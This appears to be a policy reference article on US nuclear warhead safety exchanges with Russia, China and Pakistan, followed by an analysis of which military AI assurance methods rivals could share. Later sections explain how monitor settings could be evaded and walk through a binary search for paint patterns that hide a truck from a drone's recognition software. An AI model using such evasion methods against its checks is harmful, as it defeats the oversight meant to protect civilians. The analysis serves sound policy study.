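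Russia suspended the 2013 research agreement in 2016, along with an agreement on disposing of plutonium. Roth judged the practical effect of suspending the research agreement negligible, because no joint research was taking place under it.

Arms control outlasted the laboratory exchanges by about a decade. The 2010 New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *New START*. A month earlier, the Quincy Institute had argued that the nuclear powers still had good reasons to cooperate and a limited opportunity to do so.

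No successor to WSSX exists, although on paper Article 8 still obliges the two governments to protect the sensitive information they received under it.

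## Why did Russia receive more than China or Pakistan?

WSSX was one of several times the United States considered helping another country control its nuclear weapons. American officials told the Soviet Union about coded locks (PALs) in the early 1960s. They later helped China and Pakistan with security but gave neither country the locks. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Ding, 2024) compares these three cases with the Russian exchanges and argues that what a country can share depends on how complex the technology is and on whether the two countries' engineers have already worked together.

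### Ding's argument

A country can share a simple safety device by explaining the idea behind it. An engineer who hears that a coded switch can interrupt a weapon's arming circuit can then design one, and neither country has to describe its weapons to the other.

A complex device is part of the weapon's design, so it is much harder to explain on its own. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how American engineers protect a modern warhead. Barriers surround the parts that could set off the explosive. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through only after the switch receives a particular pattern, which is not in the weapon until the crew arms the weapon. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. Weak links add protection in a fire.

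Engineers use several sets of these devices and estimate the risk that all of them fail by multiplying each set's chance of failure. If each of two sets fails in one accident in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail in one accident in a million. But suppose one accident in 10,000 is violent enough to crush both sets. The combined risk is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the engineers' estimate. An outside adviser can't judge whether two sets would fail together without knowing where they are in the warhead and what lies between them.

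Complex devices also require tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together. Even American laboratories can lose it. Weaver recalls that the laboratories stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s, and that the engineers who later worked on the W76-1 warhead had to track down the reasons for their predecessors' choices. Foreign engineers without access to the records or the people would find this harder.

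Both sides also risk exposing a weakness, because asking for a better lock suggests that the present one is inadequate, and explaining how a lock works may show how to defeat it. Ding argued that engineers can overcome these problems only if they have a record of working together. Engineers with that record know how their counterparts think and have some evidence of how those counterparts handle what they learn.

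Ding tested the argument with archival records and 20 interviews, comparing the complexity of the technology with the amount of earlier cooperation in each case:

| Case | Earlier technical cooperation | Simple technology | Complex technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Little | US shared the idea of early PALs | Not at issue |
| China, 1990–1999 | Limited | US shared physical protection methods | US withheld PALs |
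| Pakistan, after 2001 | Little | US gave basic security help | Both sides held back on PALs |
| Russia, under WSSX | Substantial | US shared equipment and methods | The two sides shared more complex technology |

The comparison is easier because the United States was the main supplier in every case, although its policies changed a great deal over those forty years.

### Telling the Soviets about the first locks

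In 1960 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked two consultants, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to study how the United States might use the locks. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy them for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands. His order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), covered weapons already in place as well as later ones, so engineers had to be able to add the first locks to existing weapons.

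The locks were meant to stop enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops from using the weapons, but *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists America's own allies as the original concern. The Soviet Union had an obvious interest in knowing that an allied officer could not use an American bomb without permission. The United States also stood to benefit if the Soviets fitted their own locks.

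American officials publicized the locks and briefed the Soviets on them between 1961 and 1963. The two countries had done almost no weapons work together, and in October 1962 they came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The case therefore supports Ding's claim that rivals can share a simple idea without much trust, though it doesn't show that the Soviets used the idea.

Later locks were harder to share because designers put them deep inside the warhead. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing one should be very hard.

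### China asks for the locks

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Agnew, who had studied the locks for Congress, later carried a Chinese request for them to Washington. Agnew directed Los Alamos until 1979 and hosted a Chinese scientific delegation there in July 1978. One delegate, the physicist Yang Fujia, had close ties to China's weapons program. In 1982 Yang arranged for Agnew, by then a private citizen, to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur.

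The Chinese asked Agnew for help with PALs. Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

The treaty was a weak reason to refuse China. It forbids nuclear powers to give anyone nuclear weapons or control of them, and to help countries without nuclear weapons make them. But China counts as a nuclear power under the treaty because it exploded a nuclear device in 1964, before the 1967 cutoff. American secrecy law was a better reason, at least for withholding the details of a working lock. The basic idea had been public for twenty years, so the Chinese presumably wanted more than that.

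By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues at Los Alamos thought China needed help with warhead safety. They believed China had designed its weapons mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons were apparently not "one-point safe", meaning that an explosion starting at a single point, as in a crash, might set off a nuclear detonation. China also seemed not to have introduced explosives that are harder to set off by accident.

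Chinese weapons scientists were interested in working on safety. In October 1994, after visiting their main center at Mianyang, Hecker recommended a program that would include safety, basic science, civilian work and the control of nuclear material.

### The China laboratory program

In July 1994 the State Department asked the Department of Energy to start scientific exchanges with China, but suggested limiting them at first to arms control and nonproliferation. Prindle, who managed Sandia's China programs, writes in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that officials from six American agencies oversaw the exchanges and that the United States sent no money to China. Each side had to contribute something of its own.

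The main project, in the summer of 1998, was a demonstration near Beijing of how to protect and account for nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the instruments to measure it. The Americans supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and accounting software. Neither side had to describe a warhead because the engineers were only protecting a room.

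The Chinese also turned down some proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested analyzing ground vibrations from mining in both countries, which would help distinguish mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared revealing data that others could use to work out the size of past explosions. China's main weapons laboratory said the work was outside its scope.

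The next step would have brought China closer to what Russia was receiving. Sandia and the Chinese weapons laboratory planned to adapt a system for tracking and remotely monitoring shipments of nuclear material, which had much in common with the container monitoring Sandia was then developing with Russia. Prindle listed the project as an accepted proposal, due to start in November 1998. So the United States was willing to share this kind of technology with China after only about three years of formal cooperation between the laboratories.

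### The Cox report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, one of the most advanced American warheads. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to include espionage at the nuclear laboratories. It concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs, and newspaper reports of the story in early 1999 caused a political uproar.

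The scandal ended the laboratory program. China broke off contact with the American laboratories for several years, and American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact too. In *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), Livermore denied that weapons scientists had had uncontrolled contacts and insisted that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. Livermore was defending its own program, but Prindle had also described close government supervision a year earlier, before the scandal.

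A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel also thought the scientific contacts might benefit safety and recommended assessing them separately. Hecker says the government ignored this advice. He has a personal stake because he had led the laboratory at the center of the accusations, but the panel had no such stake.

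Starting in 2004, when relations between the two governments were good, Hecker and a Chinese colleague tried to revive the program. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and beneficial to both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Cooperation with civilian Chinese institutes resumed, but the weapons scientists mostly stayed out of it.

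Even the civilian contacts between the US and Chinese governments have since broken down. In July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) held unofficial talks with Chinese specialists at a training center near Beijing that the two countries had opened together ten years earlier.

### Pakistan and the hidden off switch

The United States began helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after the attacks of September 2001. The help, worth about $100 million, consisted of basic security measures such as equipment and training for guards. Neither side was willing to extend it to the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. Both feared exposing their secrets, and the Pakistanis also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

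This fear was hard to dispel. When the Russians suspected a backdoor in their American inventory software, they could read the code before installing it. To reassure Pakistan in the same way, the Americans would have had to explain exactly how the lock worked, which might have helped someone defeat similar locks on American weapons. Pakistan would also have had to reveal enough about its warheads for the lock to fit.

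The Americans could have got around this by describing the principle and letting the Pakistanis build their own lock, as they had done with the Soviets. A simple lock might have stopped a careless or disobedient officer, though not a skilled thief with time to take the weapon apart.

Pakistan's case fits Ding's argument. The United States and Pakistan were partners against terrorism, but their weapons engineers had no long history of working together, and the United States provided only basic help. The case also fits a simpler explanation, that neither government trusted the other very much.

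### When a lock makes an arsenal more dangerous

The United States might also withhold locks because they could lead a country to take more risks. A government that doesn't trust its safeguards may keep its warheads in pieces or far from its missiles. Once it has good locks and safety devices, it may feel able to assemble the weapons and send them to military bases.

American weapons changed in a similar way. Crews once kept the nuclear material separate from the bomb until shortly before use, so an accident posed no risk of a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the material inside. Weaver notes that this made the weapons quicker to use, but engineers had to rely on switches rather than separation to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

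Suppose a country has ten assembled weapons, each with a one-in-10,000 chance per year of unauthorized use. The total risk is about 0.1 percent a year. A new lock cuts the chance for each weapon to one in 50,000, and the government responds by increasing the number of assembled weapons to 100. The total risk rises to about 0.2 percent a year, because the number of weapons grew tenfold while the lock made each one only five times safer.

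This argument applies much more to Pakistan than to Russia. Russia already had thousands of assembled warheads and was bringing many of them home to dismantle, so American help could hardly have encouraged it to deploy more. Pakistan had a small arsenal and more room to change how it kept its weapons. Helping Pakistan could also have encouraged other countries to build nuclear weapons, if they expected the United States to help make the weapons safe afterwards.

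The opposing view is that a country that feels threatened will deploy its weapons with or without locks, so withholding the locks only makes the weapons more dangerous. Two studies in the mid-1990s, one by Sandia and one by a NATO workshop, considered safety and security exchanges among the five recognized nuclear powers, including China. Weaver reports that they found that this could make an adversary's weapons more ready or reliable, but concluded that the exchanges would still be worthwhile. They recommended informal contacts and advised against a formal summit.

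### Law, politics and command

Law explains part of the difference between Russia and Pakistan. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't recognize it as a nuclear power, and helping with its warheads could break the treaty's ban on assistance. But the treaty treats Russia and China alike, and American secrecy law did not exempt either of them as an ally, so law can't explain why American engineers discussed warhead safety with Russia and not with China.

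US domestic politics explains the difference better. The work in Russia had powerful supporters in Congress, who feared that warheads or material would go missing after the Soviet collapse. Hecker expected similar turmoil in the Chinese nuclear complex but did not find it. Most officials in Washington worried more about Chinese spying and possible Chinese help to the nuclear and missile programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The United States and Russia renewed WSSX in 2000, a year after the Cox report ended the China program.

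Some officials may also have thought that the United States had less to gain from exchanges with China. American and Russian weapons scientists met as equals, since their countries had conducted 1,054 and 715 nuclear tests respectively. China had conducted about 45, so its scientists would have learned more from an exchange than they could teach.

A country might also turn down a coded lock because of its own command system, even if the lock is simple and the country trusts the supplier. A lock is most useful to leaders who have sent weapons to distant units and worry that someone might use them without orders. Leaders who keep their warheads in a few central stores under trusted guards already have much of the control a lock would provide. They may even see a lock as a danger, because an attack that killed the people with the codes could leave the weapons useless.

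### Joint work and political warmth

Four cases are too few to separate all these explanations. The Russian case is especially hard to interpret because technical cooperation and political relations improved together. The joint nuclear test measurements of 1988 came as the Cold War was ending, and the laboratory visits of 1992 came just after the Soviet Union broke up. Either the technical cooperation or the better political relations could have made the later exchanges possible.

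Cases where technical cooperation did not follow political relations are more useful. The Soviet briefings of the early 1960s took place when relations were terrible, which suggests that sharing simple ideas doesn't require friendship. The United States refused China's request for locks in 1982, although the two countries had recently established full relations and both regarded the Soviet Union as a threat. Their weapons engineers barely knew each other, so the refusal supports Ding's argument, although officials gave a legal reason for it.

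The later Chinese record fits the theory less well. By 1994, American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade. John Hopkins, who led the weapons program at Los Alamos, toured Lop Nur and several Chinese weapons sites in 1990. The Chinese asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Department of Energy refused. Ding could reply that tours and lectures are not joint work. The Americans and Russians had measured each other's nuclear explosions and run experiments side by side, while most of the joint work with China was in basic physics or civilian safeguards. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone applying the theory has to decide beforehand what counts as cooperation.

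China's contacts with Russia also raise doubts about whether joint work leads to sharing on safety. The two countries' weapons institutes have cooperated since the early 1990s. In 1993 a Russian team went to Mianyang to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind useful in weapons research. Hecker found many signs of scientific work in open Russian sources but little mention of safety or security. The Los Alamos group did suspect in 1994 that Russia had helped China with PALs, though it was only guessing. If it was right, the American refusal had not kept the technology from China.

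### How far inside the warhead?

The contrast between Russia and China also depends on comparing similar technologies. Ding counts what Russia received as more complex, and much of it did combine sensors, radios and software. But a system such as TOBOS monitored containers and vehicles from outside the warhead, while an advanced PAL is part of the weapon. An external device such as a radio tag can be sophisticated without revealing anything about the warhead.

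Sorting the technologies by where they are used makes the difference between the two countries look smaller:

| Technology | Where it is used | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, alarms and accounting software | Building | Shared | Shared |
| Remote monitoring | Container or vehicle | Developed and tested jointly | Planned for late 1998 |
| Methods for removing old explosive | Inside the warhead | Shared in 2000 | Outside the approved program |
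| Advanced PALs | Inside the warhead | Reactions to Russian ideas, but no description | Refused |

For buildings and containers, the program with Russia differed mainly in having more money and lasting longer. The Cox report cut off the Chinese program just as it was reaching the monitoring stage. Complexity can't explain the cutoff, because the two laboratories had already agreed to the work.

Russia did receive more help than China or Pakistan with work inside the warhead. American engineers gave a talk on removing old explosive only after years of contact, as Ding's theory would predict. But the talk described a method that the Russians could apply on their own, so it was closer to the simple ideas of the 1960s than to a working lock.

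The negative guidance on PALs is therefore the best evidence for Ding's claim about complex technology. It is the only known case in which the United States helped a rival with something as deeply built in as the locks it refused China. The evidence that this guidance was given is the recollection of one American participant, Paul White, and how much the Russians learned from the guidance is unknown.

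## Which methods for assuring military AI would pass the same screening?

AI assurance is the testing, analysis, monitoring and evidence that engineers use to justify confidence that an AI system will behave as intended. Rival militaries that wanted to cooperate on it would have to decide what to share, much as the warhead laboratories did. General methods and procedures would mostly pass the six screening questions of the 1990s, and the details of a working system would mostly fail them. Many cases in between are harder to judge than they were for warheads, because a safer AI weapon is often also a more effective one.

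### Testing a drone's software

Suppose a drone searches for military trucks. Its recognition software, or model, has learned to tell them from other vehicles using thousands of labeled pictures. When the software marks a vehicle as a military truck, an officer decides whether to attack it. The software can miss a military truck, or it can raise a false alarm by marking a civilian bus as one.

Engineers have several ways to find these mistakes or limit the harm they do:

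| Method | What engineers do | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Test and evaluation | Run the system under chosen conditions and measure the results | Show it pictures of civilian vehicles and count the false alarms |
| Verification | Check, by mathematical proof where possible, that the system meets a written requirement | Prove that the drone cannot fire without the officer's approval |
| Safety case | Write a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use | Argue that it is safe enough for open desert by day |
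| Run-time monitor | Add a separate program that checks the system while it is working | Block an attack when the picture is too dark |
| Adversarial testing | Try to make the system fail | Look for paint patterns that make a bus resemble a truck |
| Incident records | Log failures and near misses and look for their causes | Record every false alarm that the officer caught |

Engineers test ordinary weapons in many of these ways too, but a model is harder to test. They can try only a sample of the practically unlimited number of possible pictures, and retraining the model to fix one mistake may cause others. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that many AI components are difficult to test comprehensively and that the tools needed to do so are still emerging.

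The Pentagon publishes much of its general guidance. A manual from the Department of Defense (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For tests during development, the department published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September. According to *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), the February guidebook covers the data behind a model, including synthetic data. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) urged the Pentagon to treat testing as a process that starts with the design, instead of a single event.

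Militaries already use such systems. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports that simple autonomy guides drones in Ukraine and that Israel has used AI to choose targets in Gaza. Much military AI is decision support, software that advises a human decision-maker. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the spread of AI into more kinds of military operations is now a more urgent problem than autonomy. An officer who has a few seconds to approve an attack depends heavily on the software's label, so the drone needs testing even though a person makes the final decision.

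### Looking for an AI equivalent of the coded lock

A permissive action link (PAL) makes a nuclear bomb harder to misuse without making it more powerful, so people who worry about AI weapons have looked for an equivalent. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, made the main official proposal in its 2021 final report. The report's chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, recommended research on ways to stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming AI weapons. The commissioners thought the United States could share some of these methods with Russia and China. Jason Matheny, whom the commission's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* lists as a member, has also called for a PAL for AI.

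In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI cited the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union, which it dated to the 1970s instead of the early 1960s. The commissioners wrote that it was unclear whether AI had an equivalent, a technology that would reduce the risk of unauthorized or accidental escalation without greatly improving a weapon's military performance. If someone developed one, they wanted officials to decide case by case whether to share it.

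The analogy works better for unauthorized use than for accidents. The drone's designers could require a code before it arms, as PALs do for warheads, and the code would stop a thief without affecting how well the software recognizes trucks. But the code wouldn't help if an authorized officer launched the drone and the software then marked a bus as a truck. Much of the worry about AI is about failures like this during authorized use, which PALs don't prevent.

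Two of the commission's other ideas deal with accidents more directly. One is an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave near each other, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. The other is "automated escalation tripwires", which would prevent a system from escalating a conflict in certain situations unless a person intervened. For example, two countries could program their drones not to attack anything near a nuclear base without a new human decision. Because a tripwire can only stop an attack, it resembles the separate safety devices in a warhead more than most AI safety measures do.

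RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also starts from the PAL precedent but is more cautious. It says the United States should probably avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents, because many AI safety techniques also make AI more capable.

### Four risks and four research areas

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared several kinds of cooperation. The 22 authors, from universities and policy institutes, considered AI safety research in general and not weapons in particular. They asked whether joint work might:

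- make the most advanced AI more capable
- help a rival catch up with the leader or get further ahead
- expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software

They then rated four research areas:

| Research area | Advances AI in general | Gives the rival an advantage | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
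|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" much as arms inspectors do, to mean confirming a claim someone has made about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Verification rates well because the two sides can limit each check to facts they have agreed to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. The main dangers are that inspectors in a data center might notice how its security works, and that a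 partner might build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. To reduce the second danger, the partners could publish the verification software and pay outsiders to find flaws.

Shared protocols rate best because they put into writing what both sides already know. The authors think that agreement is easier when a protocol specifies a result instead of a technique. A protocol for the drone might require fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles without explaining how to achieve this. One protocol they suggest, a counterpart to warhead security, is a common standard for protecting AI models from theft. Like the engineers of the 1990s, the partners would have to keep to general principles to avoid revealing weaknesses in their own defenses. Countries could also try to write standards that favor their own companies.

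Evaluations rate worse partly because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. Telling language models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks. A tester who shares such a technique also shows others how to improve their models' performance. Scores for a dangerous ability can also give developers a target. Infrastructure poses a problem because computers and software for safety research also work for other research.

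The paper's ratings are preliminary judgments, and it does not compare the benefits of cooperating in each area. A protocol that contains nothing new is safe to share, but others may learn little from it for the same reason. The paper also holds that rivals should not rule out working together on evaluations or infrastructure.

Bucknall and colleagues took a favorable view of joint research on verification methods, many of them for civilian AI. That need not conflict with NSCAI's judgment in 2021 that countries could not verify a ban on autonomous weapons. The commissioners reasoned that inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice, which no military would allow. Two countries could develop a verification method together long before either would let the other use it on its drones.

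None of the six screening questions covers the risk of a backdoor, although the Russians feared one in their American inventory software and the Pakistanis feared one in American locks. The risk matters more for AI, because most of what the two sides would share is software.

### Words, procedures and test methods

A shared vocabulary passes all six questions easily. The Chinese word *anquan*, like its Russian counterpart, covers both safety and security, so Chinese and American engineers would need to say which one they meant. They would also need to agree on what counts as a false alarm or an incident. Agreeing on these terms would reveal nothing about a particular drone. Agreement may still take a long time. Countries began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, and seven years later NSCAI noted that they still had no common definition of them.

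Approval procedures also do well in the screening. A public Pentagon directive from 2012, as NSCAI described it, requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before its development begins and again before troops receive it. Engineers must test it again if its operating state changes. The United States would give away nothing by explaining these rules to a rival, but it would learn nothing unless the rival replied. In 2021 NSCAI found that Russia and China had published no equivalent, so an exchange might fail the question about mutual gain at first. RAND points out that China has something to offer in return, because all three of its AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. Both sides would have to leave out how the procedures work in combat. If an enemy knew how many attacks an officer could review in a minute, it could send enough decoys to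 overwhelm the officer.

Test design is the plan for what to test and how much testing is enough. NSCAI's draft lists the amount of testing among the unsolved problems, but part of the answer is ordinary statistics. Suppose that the drone must raise fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles. If its true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance that it would get through *n* random pictures without a false alarm would be:

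0.999^*n*

This falls to about 5 percent when *n* is 3,000. So if the software makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures, its engineers can be about 95 percent confident that it meets the requirement. The calculation assumes that the pictures resemble what the drone will encounter in use. If they all show sunny roads, the engineers can't use the result to predict how the software will behave in snow.

Two rivals could work through this arithmetic together without showing each other any pictures. General advice on testing is already public, and a Chinese website that distributes reports carries the Department of Defense's February guidebook. The test plan for a particular drone is more sensitive, because a long series of tests in snow may reveal where its owner expects to fight or what worries its designers.

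### A monitor and a test result

A generic monitor would be the AI counterpart of protecting a warhead "through external means". It might work like this:

1. The camera sends each picture to both the recognition software and the monitor.
2. The monitor checks that the picture is bright enough, that it resembles the pictures from testing and that the drone is inside its permitted area.
3. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the attack and alerts the officer.
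4. The monitor records what happened.

Engineers can explain all of this without describing the recognition software. Bucknall and colleagues also thought that jointly evaluating monitoring systems would avoid some of the risks of jointly evaluating the models themselves. But the monitor's settings would have to stay secret, because an enemy who knew the exact brightness limit could use smoke to keep the drone from attacking, much as a saboteur could disable a nuclear weapon by entering wrong codes. To avoid backdoors, each country could write its own code from a common design. Even a good monitor would miss some mistakes, such as a bus that the software mislabels in a clear picture.

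A pass-or-fail result reveals more because it concerns a real weapon. A country might want to show its rival that its drone rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to look for ways to show that an AI weapon works as intended "without revealing sensitive operational details". The two countries could adapt the information barrier from warhead inspections, which measured a secret object and displayed only a yes or a no.

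Only the owner had something to hide when a warhead was measured, but in the drone test the owner wants to hide the model and the tester has to hide the pictures. An owner who saw the pictures beforehand could train the model on them, and it would then do better in the test than in use. Both sides would therefore have to load their secrets into a sealed computer that runs the test, displays the result and erases everything else. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that a secure computing environment can keep test data private, but a military would need much more confidence in such an environment before entrusting it with a weapon's software.

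Software is also easier to change than plutonium, so the owner could pass the test and then install a different model. The sealed computer could also calculate a fingerprint of the software, a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the file. An inspector could later compare it with the fingerprint of the software on the drone, but would need access to the drone. NSCAI suggested a related method, in which AI weapons would keep records that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check if they suspected a violation.

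### What repeated results give away

Repeated pass-or-fail results can reveal as much as the yes-or-no answers about plutonium did. A tester who could change the pass mark between tests would soon narrow down the software's false-alarm rate, so the two sides would have to fix the pass mark in advance.

With AI, the tester can also learn a lot by changing the pictures. Suppose the tester has 1,024 paint patterns, exactly one of which hides a truck from the software, and the software passes only if it finds every truck. The tester first shows it pictures of trucks in 512 of the patterns. If the software fails, the hiding pattern is among those 512; otherwise it is in the other half. Each further test halves the number of patterns left, so after ten tests the tester knows how to hide a truck from the drone. A more lenient pass mark would slow the search but probably not stop it.

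The owner can also learn from the results, adjusting the software after each failure and submitting it again. Eventually the software may pass because it suits those particular pictures, without being any safer. Using new pictures each time would prevent this but give the tester more chances to search for weaknesses.

The two sides could avoid this by having the sealed computer choose the test pictures. They would agree on the types of vehicle and weather and build a large pool of pictures, from which the computer would draw some at random for each test. They would also have to limit the number of tests and use only pictures of civilian vehicles. A tester could still learn something about which civilian vehicles cause false alarms, but would not learn how to hide a military truck.

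### Failures, pictures and the model

A list of failure conditions might record that the software misses trucks under wet camouflage netting or at steep camera angles. Another country's engineers could use the list to check their own drone for the same faults. But that country's army could also use it to hide trucks from the sender's drone, so the list fails the screening question about the sender's safeguards. Even a failure that endangers civilians is useful to an enemy. If the list shows that the software often ignores missile launchers that look like ambulances, an enemy could paint its launchers to look like ambulances.

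At the 2000 dismantlement workshop, the Americans described past accidents and what they had changed afterwards. A military could likewise describe an AI failure in general terms once it had fixed the cause on every drone. It could share a blank incident form at any time, because it shows what to record without revealing what went wrong.

Test images from a military camera reveal how sharp its images are, and images of the other side's trucks may reveal how the sender spied on them. Engineers can also train software on test images, so a good collection would directly help a rival find more targets. Images of ambulances and school buses taken with ordinary cameras are much less sensitive, and two militaries might agree to share a set of them. But if the test used those same images, either military could train its software to pass it.

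Sharing the model itself would fail every screening question. A copied model can run on any suitable computer, whereas a stolen warhead drawing is of little use without plutonium and a factory. A rival with a copy could also look for weaknesses in private, running as many tests as it liked, so any limit on the number of tests would no longer matter.

The grades below are this reference's own analysis, and no government has adopted them. They use the three levels that Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF described: open to the world, limited to specialists from the two sides, and never shared. "Yes" is always the favorable answer, so for the question about safeguards it means that the sender's own safeguards remain secure.

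| Item | Unclassified on both sides? | Safety, not performance? | Explainable from outside? | Sender's safeguards stay safe? | Both sides gain? | Containable or harmless if leaked? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Approval procedures | Yes, in outline | Yes | Yes | Yes, without combat details | If both reply | Yes | Open |
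| Test design | Yes, in general form | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Open for general methods, limited for detailed plans |
| Generic monitor | Yes, without settings | Mostly | Yes | Yes, without settings | Yes | Mostly | Open in principle, limited for the design |
| Pass-or-fail result | If both agree to release it | If it counts only false alarms | Yes, with a sealed computer | If tests are few and random | Yes | Mostly | Limited |
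| List of failure conditions | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Never while the weapon is in use |
| Test images | Mostly no | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Never, except ordinary civilian pictures |
| The model | No | No | No | No | No | No | Never |

### Better tests and better weapons

The main objection to sharing any of these methods is that US policy in the 1990s kept reliability and performance out of the exchanges, while much of AI assurance is about reliability. Warhead designers can improve safety with separate parts, such as a weaklink that fails in a fire, but the drone relies on the same ability to recognize vehicles both to avoid hitting the bus and to find the truck.

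Suppose the drone flies over 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military trucks. The software marks 90 of the trucks and also 99 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. More than half of the 189 vehicles it marks are civilian. Better testing helps the engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent, so the software now marks the same 90 trucks but only about 10 civilian vehicles. This makes the drone much safer for civilians, but also a better weapon, because an army that attacked every marked vehicle would need about 100 missiles instead of 189 to hit the same trucks.

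The Pentagon does not clearly separate the two goals either. Its page about testing autonomy describes the aim as "trusted mission capability", which covers both avoiding accidents and doing the job well. The American ground rules of October 1995 put activities that directly improved military performance off limits, so officials would probably have refused a Russian request for help with such tests.

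RAND gives examples from civilian AI. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but the same technique can train a model to follow any values they choose. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also help train it to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of this themselves, but argues that even a lead of a few months could be valuable.

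The objection is much weaker against measures that can only stop an attack. An approval procedure, a tripwire or a monitor that blocks attacks in the dark does not help the drone find more trucks, and may cause it to miss some. These measures pass the screening, as do a shared vocabulary and a common form for reporting incidents.

A pass-or-fail result gets through the screening if the test counts only false alarms. Software that never marked anything as a target would pass such a test, but the owner can measure in private how many trucks the drone finds. The rival needs to know only that the drone rarely mistakes buses for trucks. Since the result would still show the rival that the weapon is selective, there is a reason to share the result and not the methods that produced it.

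General test methods would pass the screening mainly because they are already public. Refusing to discuss a Pentagon guidebook that a rival can download protects very little. An experienced tester could still explain which advice matters most, and that tacit knowledge might improve the rival's weapons. Officials could allow a lecture on published statistics but refuse to help the rival apply them to its own drone. Detailed test plans, failure lists, military pictures and the model itself would not pass, because they would help the rival build a better weapon or defeat the sender's.

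Even a measure that only stops attacks may make war more dangerous by making commanders more willing to use AI. For example, a commander who trusted the drone's monitor might send the drone over a town instead of an empty desert. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which can encourage people to drive faster, and warns that even talks about procedures could have this effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the overall risk, because competitors then deploy less mature systems sooner.

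As with coded locks, how much this matters depends on what militaries would do without help. The reports from Ukraine and Gaza suggest that armies use AI without waiting for good monitors. The danger is greater for uses that commanders still avoid because they don't trust the software.

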